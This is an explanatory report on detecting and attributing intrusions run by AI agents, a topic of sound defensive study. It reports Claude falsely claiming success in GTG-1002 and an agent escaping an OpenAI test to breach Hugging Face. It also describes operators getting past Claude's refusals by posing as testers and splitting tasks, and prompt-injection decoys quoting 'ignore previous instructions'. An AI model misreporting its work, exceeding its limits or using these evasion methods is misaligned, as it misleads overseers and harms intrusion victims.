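# Detecting and attributing intrusions carried out by AI agents

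## What detecting and attributing an AI-run intrusion means

A computer intrusion is unauthorised access to someone else's computers, usually for theft, spying or sabotage. Until recently a person directed each one, either typing commands or launching scripts that repeat fixed steps. AI agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools, can now do much of that directing. An agent chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which agents did roughly 80 to 90% of the work, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026). Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy covers how defenders might detect such attackers.

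Detecting an AI-run intrusion means noticing the intrusion and recognising that an agent is carrying it out. Attributing it means tracing it to a source, which could be a model, a company, a customer of that company or a government. A defender can do one without the other. In July 2026, an agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified the intruder as an autonomous agent but could not name the model behind it. The agent had come out of a test at OpenAI.

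### How an agent carries out an intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under fifteen goals. Four of these are enough to follow most cases. Initial access is getting into the network, for instance with a stolen password. Persistence is keeping that access even after someone restarts the machine or changes the password. Lateral movement is going from the first machine to others, and exfiltration is stealing data by copying it out of the network. Between these steps, intruders spend much of their time looking around and collecting more passwords, and they often go back a step when something fails.

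An intruder repeatedly sends a command, reads the result and decides what to try next. A language model can do the reading and deciding, but it produces only text and cannot open a connection or run a program. It needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and runs its commands. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains that the model emits a request, the harness executes it, and the result goes back to the model as another message. In an intrusion, the model might request a command that lists the files on a server. The harness runs the command and returns the list, and the model picks a file to open.

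The model usually runs on a different machine from the harness. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the harness for Codex, the company's coding agent, sends a web request to OpenAI's servers whenever it needs the model's next step. The prompt grows with the conversation, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. An intruding agent built this way produces two streams of traffic: one between the harness and the company that runs the model, which the victim can't see, and one between the harness and the victim, which the company can't see directly.

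### Who sees what

In an invented case, Tom opens an account with a model provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. He rents a server from a cloud host, installs a harness there, and at two in the morning types one instruction, to get a furniture retailer's customer list. Then he goes to bed. The agent finds a forgotten test site, logs in with a password that someone left in a public file, creates a new user account as a foothold, moves from the test server to the database server, and copies out 40,000 customer records. The job takes fifty minutes and 212 calls to the model.

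| Observer | What it would record | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer | Requests to the test site and the address they came from; the login; the new user account; commands on both servers, if it logs commands; a large outgoing transfer | The prompts, the names of the model and harness, Tom's account |
| The model provider | Tom's account and payment details; the time of each of the 212 calls; his instruction, each command the model proposed and each output the harness sent back | Independent proof that the commands ran, or that the target was a real company |
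| The cloud host | Who rented the server and when; the times, sizes and destinations of its connections | In most cases, the contents of those connections |
| Internet service providers | Addresses, times and volumes of traffic; the names of their own subscribers | The purpose of the traffic and, in most cases, its contents |

The retailer's row is its telemetry, the records that a defender's systems make of requests, logins, commands and network traffic. Some items in it are indicators of compromise, which are concrete traces that other companies can search for in their own records, such as the address of Tom's server or the name of the new account. These help only if the next intrusion repeats them, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to repeat themselves less than earlier tools did. They cite PROMPTFLUX, malware documented by Google's threat researchers in 2025 that used Google's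 Gemini model to rewrite its entire source code every hour.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the split between the first two rows an observability gap. The provider's log ties each model call to an account but contains none of the agent's dealings with the outside world, except as text passed on by the harness. The retailer has a record of the agent's dealings with its systems but can't tie them to an account. It could report the intrusion to the provider, but a report that gives only a time, such as 2.40 a.m., does not pick out one session among all those running at that moment. A shared network address might link the two records if the harness contacted both parties from the same server, but intruders have long routed their traffic through other people's machines.

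Network operators may learn more than the table suggests. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a classifier for identifying which agent a person is using from the pattern of traffic between them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 when all the agents were in its training data and 0.85 when some were not. Only an observer on the user's side of the agent can collect this traffic, however, so the retailer, which is on the other side, cannot.

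The provider's row disappears if Tom downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can obtain and run, and uses it on his own hardware. No company then holds a log of his prompts and commands. This depends on Tom running the model himself, because companies such as Fireworks AI also serve open-weight models to paying customers and, as Chocron and colleagues note, those calls are tied to an account like any others. An operator can also divide the work between providers. One who broke into several Mexican government bodies used both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When the work is split this way, each provider holds only part of the record, and that part may look harmless by itself.

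### Five questions

Well before AI agents, Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, complained that people used the word "attribution" for three different things: finding the machine, finding the human who pressed the keys, and finding the party ultimately to blame. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, add a further target, asking *what* is carrying out an attack as distinct from *who*. For an intrusion by an agent it helps to keep five questions apart:

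1. Is the activity automated?
2. Is a language model choosing the actions?
3. Which model is it, and which harness?
4. Which provider served the model, and to which account?
5. Which person, organisation or state is responsible?

**Automation** is the easiest to establish, because the victim's telemetry is often enough. Requests arrive faster than anyone can type, at even intervals, or for twenty hours without a break. But worms and botnets (networks of hijacked machines) have automated attacks for decades by running the same playbook on every machine they reach, so speed is evidence of a program but doesn't show what kind. A slower pace doesn't rule out an agent either, since the harness has to wait for the model's reply before each step.

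A defender can recognize **a language model running an intrusion** by how it responds to what it finds. Tom's agent read a password in a public file, worked out where it might fit and tried it there. A simple script would not have done so, but a human intruder might have, so a defender wants to see both adaptation and machine-like timing. A defender can test for a model more directly with prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and written to be taken as an instruction. If the intruder obeys, that is strong evidence of a model. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against one, because developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions, as Pasquini and colleagues point out.

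A good place for such tests is a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate use, set up to attract and record attackers. Nobody has an honest reason to log in, so the defender need not sort intruders from customers. On an ordinary network that sorting is the hard part, and the reason is arithmetic. A false positive is an alarm set off by something harmless, or, for a detector of AI agents, by anything that is not an agent. The base rate is the share of all observed activity that really comes from AI agents. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the fraction of real cases that the detector catches and *f* the fraction of other cases that wrongly set it off, then by Bayes' theorem

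share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this through for intrusions in general. His example is a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, or about 100,000 events at ten records each, of which two are intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms a day alongside the two real ones. Only 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring alarms long before the share fell that low. For two alarms in three to be genuine, the detector can flag no more than about one harmless event in 100,000. The catch rate has much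 less effect on that share. With the stricter detector, lowering the catch rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of genuine alarms from 67% to 58%.

AI agents are a subset of intruders, so their base rate is even lower, and nobody has a good figure for it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that policymakers have almost no empirical basis for judging how far autonomous operations have spread. A honeypot raises the share of agents in the traffic by excluding ordinary users, but it doesn't exclude scripts, and a detector that mistakes even a small fraction of them for agents can still produce mostly false positives.

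**The model and harness** together make up what Pasquini and colleagues call the adversary configuration. To identify them, a defender needs a fingerprint, a pattern in behaviour or traffic that distinguishes one model or harness from others. For example, models differ in how they word their entries in a form, and harnesses differ in how long they let a command run. The defender collects such patterns from known agents and compares the intruder's traces with them.

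How far a match can be trusted depends on how the method was tested. In closed-set identification, the source is certain to be one of the known candidates, and the method only has to choose among them. Open-set identification also requires the method to recognise when the source is none of them. Real intrusions are open-set problems, because an attacker may use a model released last week or one he has altered himself. A method that can only choose from its list will then confidently name the wrong model. Good results on closed-set identification do not carry over to open-set identification. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tested agents that browse the web and found that the model Seed-2-lite was the easiest to pick from a list of known candidates, but its method did worse than chance at recognising the same model as an unknown on three of four sets of tasks.

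Correctly naming the model behind an intrusion lets defenders track the same configuration across attacks, but it may not identify the attacker. A popular model serves many customers at once, and an open-weight model's provider could be any of several companies or none. Lin made a similar point about human intruders, some of whom can be recognised by their typing rhythm. Without a database linking rhythms to names, an investigator learns only that the same person was behind two intrusions.

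**Identifying the provider and account** requires records that the victim does not hold. Someone has to match an event in the victim's telemetry to a call in the provider's log, using the time and some text that appears in both. The search can also start with the provider, as it did with GTG-1002, when the provider notices misuse of its service before any victim complains. Either way, the search leads to an account, which may have been opened under a false name or accessed with a stolen password. The account's owner may also be a victim. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that reads an injected instruction on a web page and begins stealing data without its owner's knowledge.

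Deciding who bears **responsibility** for an intrusion is partly a legal and political judgement, and Lin argues that forensics alone cannot settle it. In one of Lin's scenarios, an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a machine in Arkansas belonging to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it. George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime group, has taken over her machine from a keyboard in Greece. The group's leader recently dined with a friend in Russian intelligence. Investigators can trace the network address to Karen by subpoenaing her internet service provider, if it still has the logs and does not share one address among many customers. Placing George at the keyboard takes other evidence, such as a question he once posted in a hackers' forum. That evidence would still leave open whether to blame George, his gang, Russia, China or Greece.

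Agents complicate attribution because no person types each command, and an operator may have given a harmless instruction that the agent pursued in a harmful way. Agents also leave a kind of evidence that George did not. If Tom used a hosted model and the provider kept its logs, the provider has a record, under his account, of the sentence he typed at two in the morning. To find out whether someone paid him to type it, investigators would turn to bank records and witnesses.

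## The Palisade honeypot: looking for AI agents among eight million hacking attempts

In October 2024, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, published the first count of AI agents among real attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes the decoy server Palisade built to find these agents and reports its first results, which remain among the few public measurements of how common such attackers are.

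### The server and its two tests

The decoy imitates a machine reachable over SSH, the standard way to log in to a distant computer and type commands on it. Such machines constantly attract automated password-guessing. Reworr and Volkov started from Cowrie, an open-source honeypot that gives visitors a fake command line and records what they type. They made it advertise a vulnerable version of SSH and changed the standard user names and outputs to make it more convincing. They ran it at ten network addresses in various countries, gave it sensitive-looking domain names such as gov-defense-dev.il, and listed it on Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines where hackers look for targets.

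A visitor could be a script, a person or an AI agent. To tell agents from scripts, Reworr and Volkov planted text in the login greeting, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. For example, a visitor who asked for the system's details got the usual line followed by a notice about a secret command, cat8193, whose key was the name of the first US president. No real system has a cat8193 command, so a visitor who typed it with "Washington" had read and understood the notice. Ordinary scripts don't do this because they send prewritten commands and, at most, check the reply for expected patterns.

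In trials on their own agents, Reworr and Volkov found that a message presented as important news from the agent's user worked better than "ignore previous instructions". Agents complied less often when the message requested their system prompt, the standing instructions from their operator, so the server first requests something harmless, like the made-up command. Only a visitor that complies gets the next request, for a poem about its original purpose and goals on the server. The poem may reveal what the agent's operator sent it to do.

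A curious person could also pass this test by reading the notice and following it, so Palisade also measured how quickly each visitor responded. The agents in its own trials usually needed less than about 1.5 seconds per command, whereas a person needs longer to read the notice, think of Washington and type. Reworr and Volkov put the threshold at 1.7 seconds in the January 2025 version of their paper. Speed alone would not identify agents, because about 96% of all interactions with the server took less than 1.5 seconds and nearly all of those came from scripts. Finer timing patterns may help distinguish models, but Palisade used timing only to rule out people.

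Palisade calls a visitor that follows the planted instructions a "potential" AI agent, and one that also responds faster than a set threshold a "confirmed" one. One visitor followed the instructions and took 1.6 seconds per response on average, a tenth of a second under the threshold. Another also followed them but often took more than ten seconds between commands. That looks like a person typing, though a slow agent would have left the same trace. Palisade calibrated the threshold on agents running GPT-4o, and a model that reasons at length before each step could easily exceed it.

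### Fourteen potential agents

The trial run lasted a few weeks and recorded 813,202 attempts, six of them by potential agents. After three months the totals were 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. Palisade Research kept the server running and posted its totals on a public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, which showed 14 potential agents in December 2025. Mittelsteadt and colleagues found the same 14 in early 2026, by which time attempts had passed 21 million.

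| Date | Attempts | Potential agents | Potential agents per million attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | 7.4 | Reworr and Volkov |
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | 1.0 | Reworr and Volkov |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 0.8 | Palisade Research |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | Under 0.7 | Mittelsteadt and colleagues |

Only three of the 14 are confirmed, or about one for every seven million attempts.

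The 14 attempts probably came from fewer than 14 separate attackers, because the dashboard lists only seven addresses for them. Three of those addresses account for ten attempts, and two of the three are so close numerically that one operator may have used both. None of the ten attempts passed the timing test, and the three confirmed agents each came from an address that appears only once. Some of the repeat visitors may have been people who noticed the planted text and were amusing themselves.

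The ten busiest addresses on the dashboard made about 808,000 attempts between them, because scripts attack the same server repeatedly for days. Since there are fewer attackers than attempts, the share of attackers that are agents must be higher than the rate of one potential agent per million attempts. Nobody can work out how much higher from these figures.

### The base-rate problem in numbers

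Suppose a defender had used a cruder test on the same traffic, such as a program that scores how agent-like each session looks, and it had wrongly flagged only 0.01% of attempts. Over 8,130,731 attempts, it would have raised about 813 false alarms. Even if all eight potential agents were real and the program caught every one, only 8 of 821 alarms, just under 1%, would have been right. With 80 agents, the share would rise only to about 9%. For half the alarms to be right with eight agents, the program could wrongly flag no more than about one attempt in a million.

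Palisade's planted text meets that standard. It flagged only eight of the eight million attempts, so it wrongly flagged at most about one attempt in a million. But real agents seem to be about equally rare, so on this evidence alone, the eight could all be agents, all be people, or be any mixture of the two.

A second test reduces false alarms only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two tests each wrongly pass one visitor in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly pass the same visitor about once in 100 million visits. Requiring visitors to pass both would then cut the expected number of false alarms in Palisade's traffic from 813 to less than 0.1.

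Palisade's tests are not independent in this ideal sense. The timing test barely helps against scripts, which are fast. If the 813 false alarms had all been scripts with typical response times, the timing test would have left about 780 of them. It does help against people, who are the non-agents most likely to answer a question about the first president. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* says that scripts can't answer the questions and people can't answer them fast enough. Each test rules out the non-agents that the other is most likely to miss, which matters more here than multiplying two small error rates.

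A decoy makes the problem easier because it removes legitimate traffic. If the same eight agents had visited an online shop with a billion ordinary requests over those months, a test that wrongly flags 0.01% of requests would have raised another 100,000 false alarms. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that a honeypot's alerts have almost no false positives, which is true for detecting intruders but not for identifying which of them are AI agents.

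Because the server is a decoy, any language model that obeys the planted text must have broken in first. On a real shop's server, the text might catch a customer's shopping assistant or the company's own maintenance agent. Both are language models authorized to be there, so the defender would have detected a model but not an intruder.

### Agents the count could miss

Palisade's figures leave out agents that ignored the planted text. If only one agent in ten obeyed it, the eight potential agents found in the first three months would imply a total of 80, or about ten per million attempts. Agents would still have been rare among visitors to this server. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it has probably fallen, because newer models increasingly resist injected instructions. The lack of new cases in early 2026 could mean that no more agents came, or that those that did were more likely to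 ignore the text.

The server also records only a limited range of attacks. A weakly protected SSH machine mostly attracts indiscriminate scanning, which a cheap script can do well enough, and an attacker paying for a language model may prefer more valuable targets. Reworr and Volkov add that their server would not detect someone who used AI for a narrower task, such as finding software flaws, and then attacked by other means.

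The figures are also getting old. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ARTEX, an open-source attack framework built from several agents, came out in July 2026 and that criminals and spies were using it by late August. Palisade's count is good evidence that agents were rare in mass attacks on low-value targets up to early 2026, but we can infer little from it about the months since or about attackers who choose their victims.

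### Mantis

Planted text can also obstruct an agent. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), which appeared in the same month as Palisade's first results, presented Mantis, a program that runs on the machine it protects. Mantis supplements the real services with fake ones that look easy to break into, such as a file server that lets anyone in or a login page with an obvious flaw.

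Mantis normally sends its instructions only after a visitor has exploited a fake service. By then the visitor has shown hostile intent, and the researchers found that agents are easier to steer once they have made some progress. The server's next reply contains an instruction presented as the last step of the break-in. Formatting codes hide it from a person looking at a screen, but the model receives the raw text.

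The defender chooses in advance what the instruction will make the agent do. It can send the agent into a tarpit, a fake file system in which every folder contains more folders with names like "credentials_dump". In the experiments, agents kept going deeper and never turned back. The tarpit can also list thousands of folders at each level, which adds to the operator's bill at every step because the model has to read them all. The instruction can instead start a counterstrike, in which the agent runs a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

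Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three attack agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three practice machines with simple flaws. They repeated each combination ten times. The agents broke in on six to ten of every ten tries without Mantis, but less than 3% of the time with it. Mantis trapped the agent or took over its machine in about 95% of runs. Most of Mantis's failures happened when an agent couldn't exploit the fake service and moved on to the real one.

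Those results depend on 2024 models following the planted instructions. A defence that only needs the agent to accept false information might work for longer.

### Cloak, Honey, Trap

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), a USENIX Security paper, describes 15 techniques for use against AI agents, only one of which requires prompt injection. The others exploit tendencies of language models, such as taking whatever they read as true and following one lead to the end before trying another. The "cloak" techniques hide or misdescribe what is on a machine. For example, a line in a log file stating that all known flaws have been fixed can lead an agent to stop looking for them. The "trap" techniques waste an agent's time or halt it. In one, a file refers the reader to a second file for a password, the second refers to a third, and the third refers back to the first. Some models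 noticed the loop but followed it again to double-check. After three rounds, an agent running GPT-4o began to imagine hidden files, and after eight, hidden passwords.

The "honey" techniques matter most for detection. One is an obviously fake link, with "thisIsATrap" in its address, that a skilled human would leave alone but agents often follow. Another is a honeytoken, a fake password or similar bait that raises an alarm when someone uses it. The researchers put special characters into a password so that a person who copies it from the screen gets one string and a language model produces another. The version the intruder later types shows whether a person or a model read it. Some characters worked consistently on all four models tested. Unlike Palisade's notice, this bait works without the model following an instruction, and it doesn't depend on response times.

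Ayzenshteyn and colleagues measured how often each technique put false information into an agent's working notes or produced the behaviour they wanted. On average, the techniques succeeded between 55% and 67% of the time, depending on the model. But an intruder usually meets more than one piece of bait. Against Llama 3.1, the most resistant model, the chance of at least one success passed 95% after five traps and 90% after five honey techniques.

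They also planted ten items on each of 11 practice machines and ran a GPT-4o agent against each machine three times. The agent never got in, which the paper's abstract reports as a 100% success rate for the defence. That figure somewhat overstates the defence's effect, because the same agent got into only seven of the 11 machines when they had no defences.

When the researchers rephrased the planted text as an injected instruction, a few techniques worked better but most worked worse, often because the model or its provider recognised the manipulation and refused. Palisade's method could miss agents for the same reason. From the server's side, an agent that recognises the planted text as a trick and ignores it looks the same as a script that never read it.

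### Agents that expect a trap

An attacker can warn his agent about all this. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described their defences in the agent's instructions, the success rate of the planted text fell from 84% to 1%. But the agent also rejected 94% of the genuine information it found, and an intruder can't get far without using what it finds. A more balanced agent, which took a majority vote among several detectors, fell for 14% of the traps and rejected 25% of genuine information. Over ten traps, it would still have a 78% chance of falling for at least one.

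Agents can do much better at recognising a decoy as a whole. In *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), agents correctly identified 19% of honeypots unaided and 97% once the researchers told them what to look for. Counts like Palisade's could therefore miss the more careful operators, whose agents may leave before they reach the planted text.

However, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps that they said they had recognised. Prinos, Brush and Denton, of the security company Horizon3.ai, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with decisions by 47 human testers. The company's white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than on people. This is a vendor's own study, and it examined individual decisions rather than whole intrusions.

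Newer decoys rely less on a single planted message. The system in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* uses a language model to plan decoys from a web application's source code. Once a visitor gives itself away, the system sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application, where even a working attack does no harm and the defender can watch how the agent behaves.

### Running code on the attacker's machine

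A defender who struck back and took control of the machine running the harness could read the harness's configuration, find out which model it uses and perhaps learn who operates it. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues describe a related system called BlackSea, which leaves booby-trapped files on a honeypot and collects information from the attacker's machine when the files run there. They set such methods aside as not generally usable because these can count as hacking back.

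Taking control of someone else's computer without permission is itself an intrusion. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access, and neither contains a general exception for victims who strike back. Defenders can hardly excuse themselves by saying that the agent ran the command, because they wrote it and the machine's owner never agreed to it. The owner may also be a bystander, like Karen in Arkansas, and may live in a country whose laws the defender doesn't know.

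The Mantis paper acknowledges the legal and ethical difficulty, and its experiments used only isolated machines. It also notes that a careful attacker can run the agent in a sealed-off environment, where a counterstrike would gain little. The tarpit raises fewer of these problems because the agent explores only the defender's own system.

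## GTG-1002: an espionage campaign found by the model's provider

Palisade's decoy revealed little about attackers who choose their victims. Anthropic, the model's provider, found the best-known case of such attackers using AI agents in its own records. In mid-September 2025, it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Its investigators concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which they labelled GTG-1002, was using the agent to spy on companies and governments.

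Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. The main source is its 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November. Anthropic also published a shorter web post under the same title, and Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave interviews. In December, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath to Congress. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

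### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

The operators built a framework, a program that ran many instances of Claude Code and gave them tasks. An operator entered a target, and the framework directed Claude to explore the target's systems, find and exploit flaws, collect passwords and sort through whatever data it could reach. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security firms use to test defences. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work, so the operators pretended to work for security firms. The framework also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

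Claude needed a person's approval at a few points, chiefly before exploiting a flaw, before using stolen passwords to move through a network, and before the final choice of data to take. In The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), Klein gave examples of the operators' input, including "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?"

Anthropic says there were roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It doesn't explain how it counted them, but an operator had to give the framework each target, so the targets' names or addresses probably appeared in the prompts and commands that reached Anthropic's servers. The company has not named any of them. It told The Wall Street Journal that the attackers had not broken into the US government, but would not say whether any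 part of it was a target.

Successful break-ins are harder for a provider to count, because its log contains only what the harness sends and what the model writes back. In this campaign, some of Claude's statements about its own successes were false. Anthropic says its investigation "validated a handful of successful intrusions" but does not describe how. The Wall Street Journal reported "as many as four", which would be about one target in eight.

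### How much of the work the AI did

Anthropic has published no calculation behind its estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. It attributes the figure to an analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", but it's not always clear what the figure is a percentage of. In the report, it is Claude's share of "tactical work", while the humans' 10 to 20% is a share of "total effort". In the web post, it is a share of the whole campaign. Graham gave the clearest version in his written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, where he said that Claude automated 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks and that people reviewed its output and directed it in the rest.

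A share of tasks depends on how finely one divides the work and whether a two-minute approval counts as much as a four-hour scan. A share of time would give a different figure. In one of the report's two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If Claude's shortest time is paired with the person's shortest, and the longest with the longest, people contributed about 3 to 5% of the working time in each example.

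The 80 to 90% figure is best read as a rough estimate of how the system ran once it was built. Graham's description leaves out the preparation, which would raise the human share. Klein told CyberScoop (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had to do it. Anthropic adds that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. Both Klein and Graham compared Claude's contribution to the work of a team of about ten.

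### Signs of a machine

Anthropic's most quoted evidence of automation is the speed of the requests, and the company had to correct the figure. Its web post originally gave the peak as thousands of requests per second, but the next day Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At three a second, 5,000 requests take nearly half an hour. After the December hearing, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, still repeated the original figure in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, where he argued that attackers now move too fast for human defenders.

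A few requests per second is normal for a vulnerability scanner, so a defender might not investigate it. The victim could also have seen a quite different rate. Anthropic doesn't say exactly what it counted, but if it counted requests to its own service, a single command from Claude could have started a scan that sent thousands of messages to a target.

Anthropic writes that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The tempo shows that nobody was typing each request, but it is weaker evidence about supervision, because the group used many accounts and a total across all of them doesn't show how closely someone was watching any one session. The number of messages people typed in each session would be more informative, but Anthropic has not published it.

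The report contains three other signs of machine operation:

- **Parallel work.** The framework pursued several targets at once, keeping a separate record for each, and could resume an operation days later without a person reconstructing where it had got to.
- **More text in than out.** Claude received far more data than it wrote. Someone asking a chatbot for advice tends to send a short question and get a long answer, whereas an agent reading stolen files takes in a great deal and may reply with a short command.
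- **False claims of success.** Claude reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down.

A victim would have trouble seeing any of these, because it could observe only the work aimed at its own network and had no access to Claude's reports. If the agent tried a password it had made up, the victim's log would show a failed login, but most networks record many of those.

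Outsiders can sometimes infer that a group is using a language model, though. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity reported that UTA0388, a China-linked group, used language models to write phishing emails and malware. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Volexity found no single piece of evidence conclusive, but that the group's nonsensical decisions and the tempo and variety of its campaigns together gave the firm high confidence. Volexity reached this view without the provider's logs, but it was judging a model's output, which is easier than showing that an agent directed an intrusion.

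### What Anthropic saw

Anthropic's logs held both the operators' prompts and Claude's commands, so it could compare the cover story about security testing with what Claude was doing. It could also see activity across targets. According to Graham's written testimony, the group spread the work over many accounts, each running separate instances of Claude on different parts of different attacks. One account's activity might look like routine testing, and each victim would see only the attack on itself, so recognising a single operation against 30 organisations required connecting the accounts.

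Even so, detection took up to two weeks from the first attack that Anthropic could confirm. When a congressman asked why, Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had hidden its origin behind a private network of relays, broken the attack into harmless-looking parts and deceived the model. Anthropic was running several automated checks, including classifiers trained to recognise hacking and YARA rules, which search text or code for telltale patterns. One of these raised an alert, and over the next ten days human investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

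In the opening stages, Claude scanned the targets' systems and tested flaws in them. That traffic had to reach the targets, so their telemetry could have recorded it as an intrusion attempt, even if nothing in it pointed to Claude. Lee argues that the opening stages took place inside Anthropic's service, where the targets' security teams could not see them, but this is true only of the research and of writing the attack code.

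### From accounts to a state

Anthropic could trace the activity to Claude accounts fairly directly, since each request came through an account. Recognising that many accounts belonged to one operation was harder. Anthropic has not published how many accounts there were, how it connected them, or what names and payment details their owners gave. It could ban the accounts without knowing who was behind them, because the prompts and commands sent through them were sufficient grounds.

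To blame the Chinese state, Anthropic needed evidence about the people behind the campaign. Its report of 13 November asserts that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored but gives no evidence or level of confidence. Its web post makes the same judgement "with high confidence". The post's edit note lists only the corrected request rate and an added link, so Anthropic did not present the attribution as a revision.

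The evidence came out later, in Klein's interviews and Graham's testimony. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

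Activity in the usage logs followed office hours even though the operation was largely autonomous, probably because Claude had to wait for people to approve its next steps. Such timing would be less useful as evidence if agents needed less approval. It is also the easiest evidence to fake, and China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia, among others. The choice of targets is better evidence of motive, but outsiders can't assess it without knowing who the targets were.

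The overlap in infrastructure could be the strongest evidence, but Anthropic has not published any addresses or named the earlier groups, so only Anthropic and those it has told privately can check the comparison. Anthropic disclosed more about a Russian-linked group in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), where it tied its attribution to public reporting on the known group Midnight Blizzard.

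Some specialists found the attribution to China puzzling. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting to hack with AI would do better to build its own system than to use an American one whose owner was watching. She suggested that the hackers might have wanted Washington to notice. Graham's simpler explanation, given in his testimony, was that American models were the best available. He attributed this lead to limits on China's access to advanced chips and urged Congress to keep those limits. The quality of American models is a plausible reason to use Claude, but Anthropic was also using the case to support a policy it favoured.

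A Chinese Embassy spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China. Anthropic's finding about the accounts would still hold even if it were wrong about the state.

### The missing indicators

Many security specialists disliked the report, mainly because it contains no indicators of compromise. A consultant known as Kostas T called it "90% Flex 10% Value" in The Stack. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it describes.

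Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organisations can't tell whether they were victims of this campaign because they have no indicators to search for. Murray contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners had recently published on Chinese espionage, which included detailed indicators.

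Anthropic replied that it had shared indicators privately. Klein told CyberScoop that technology firms, research labs and others with information-sharing agreements had received them, and that "it's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Graham testified that the recipients included other leading AI companies. Anthropic also writes that it shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate", but it does not describe what it gave them or name the authorities it contacted.

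Private sharing helps the organisations that Anthropic identified and the companies already in its network. It does little for a victim that Anthropic missed, for example because the group attacked it with another company's model. Publishing the indicators might have achieved less than the critics hoped, since the group hid behind relays and used tools that legitimate testers also use. Still, a dated list of addresses would have let any organisation check its old logs and outside researchers test the claim about infrastructure.

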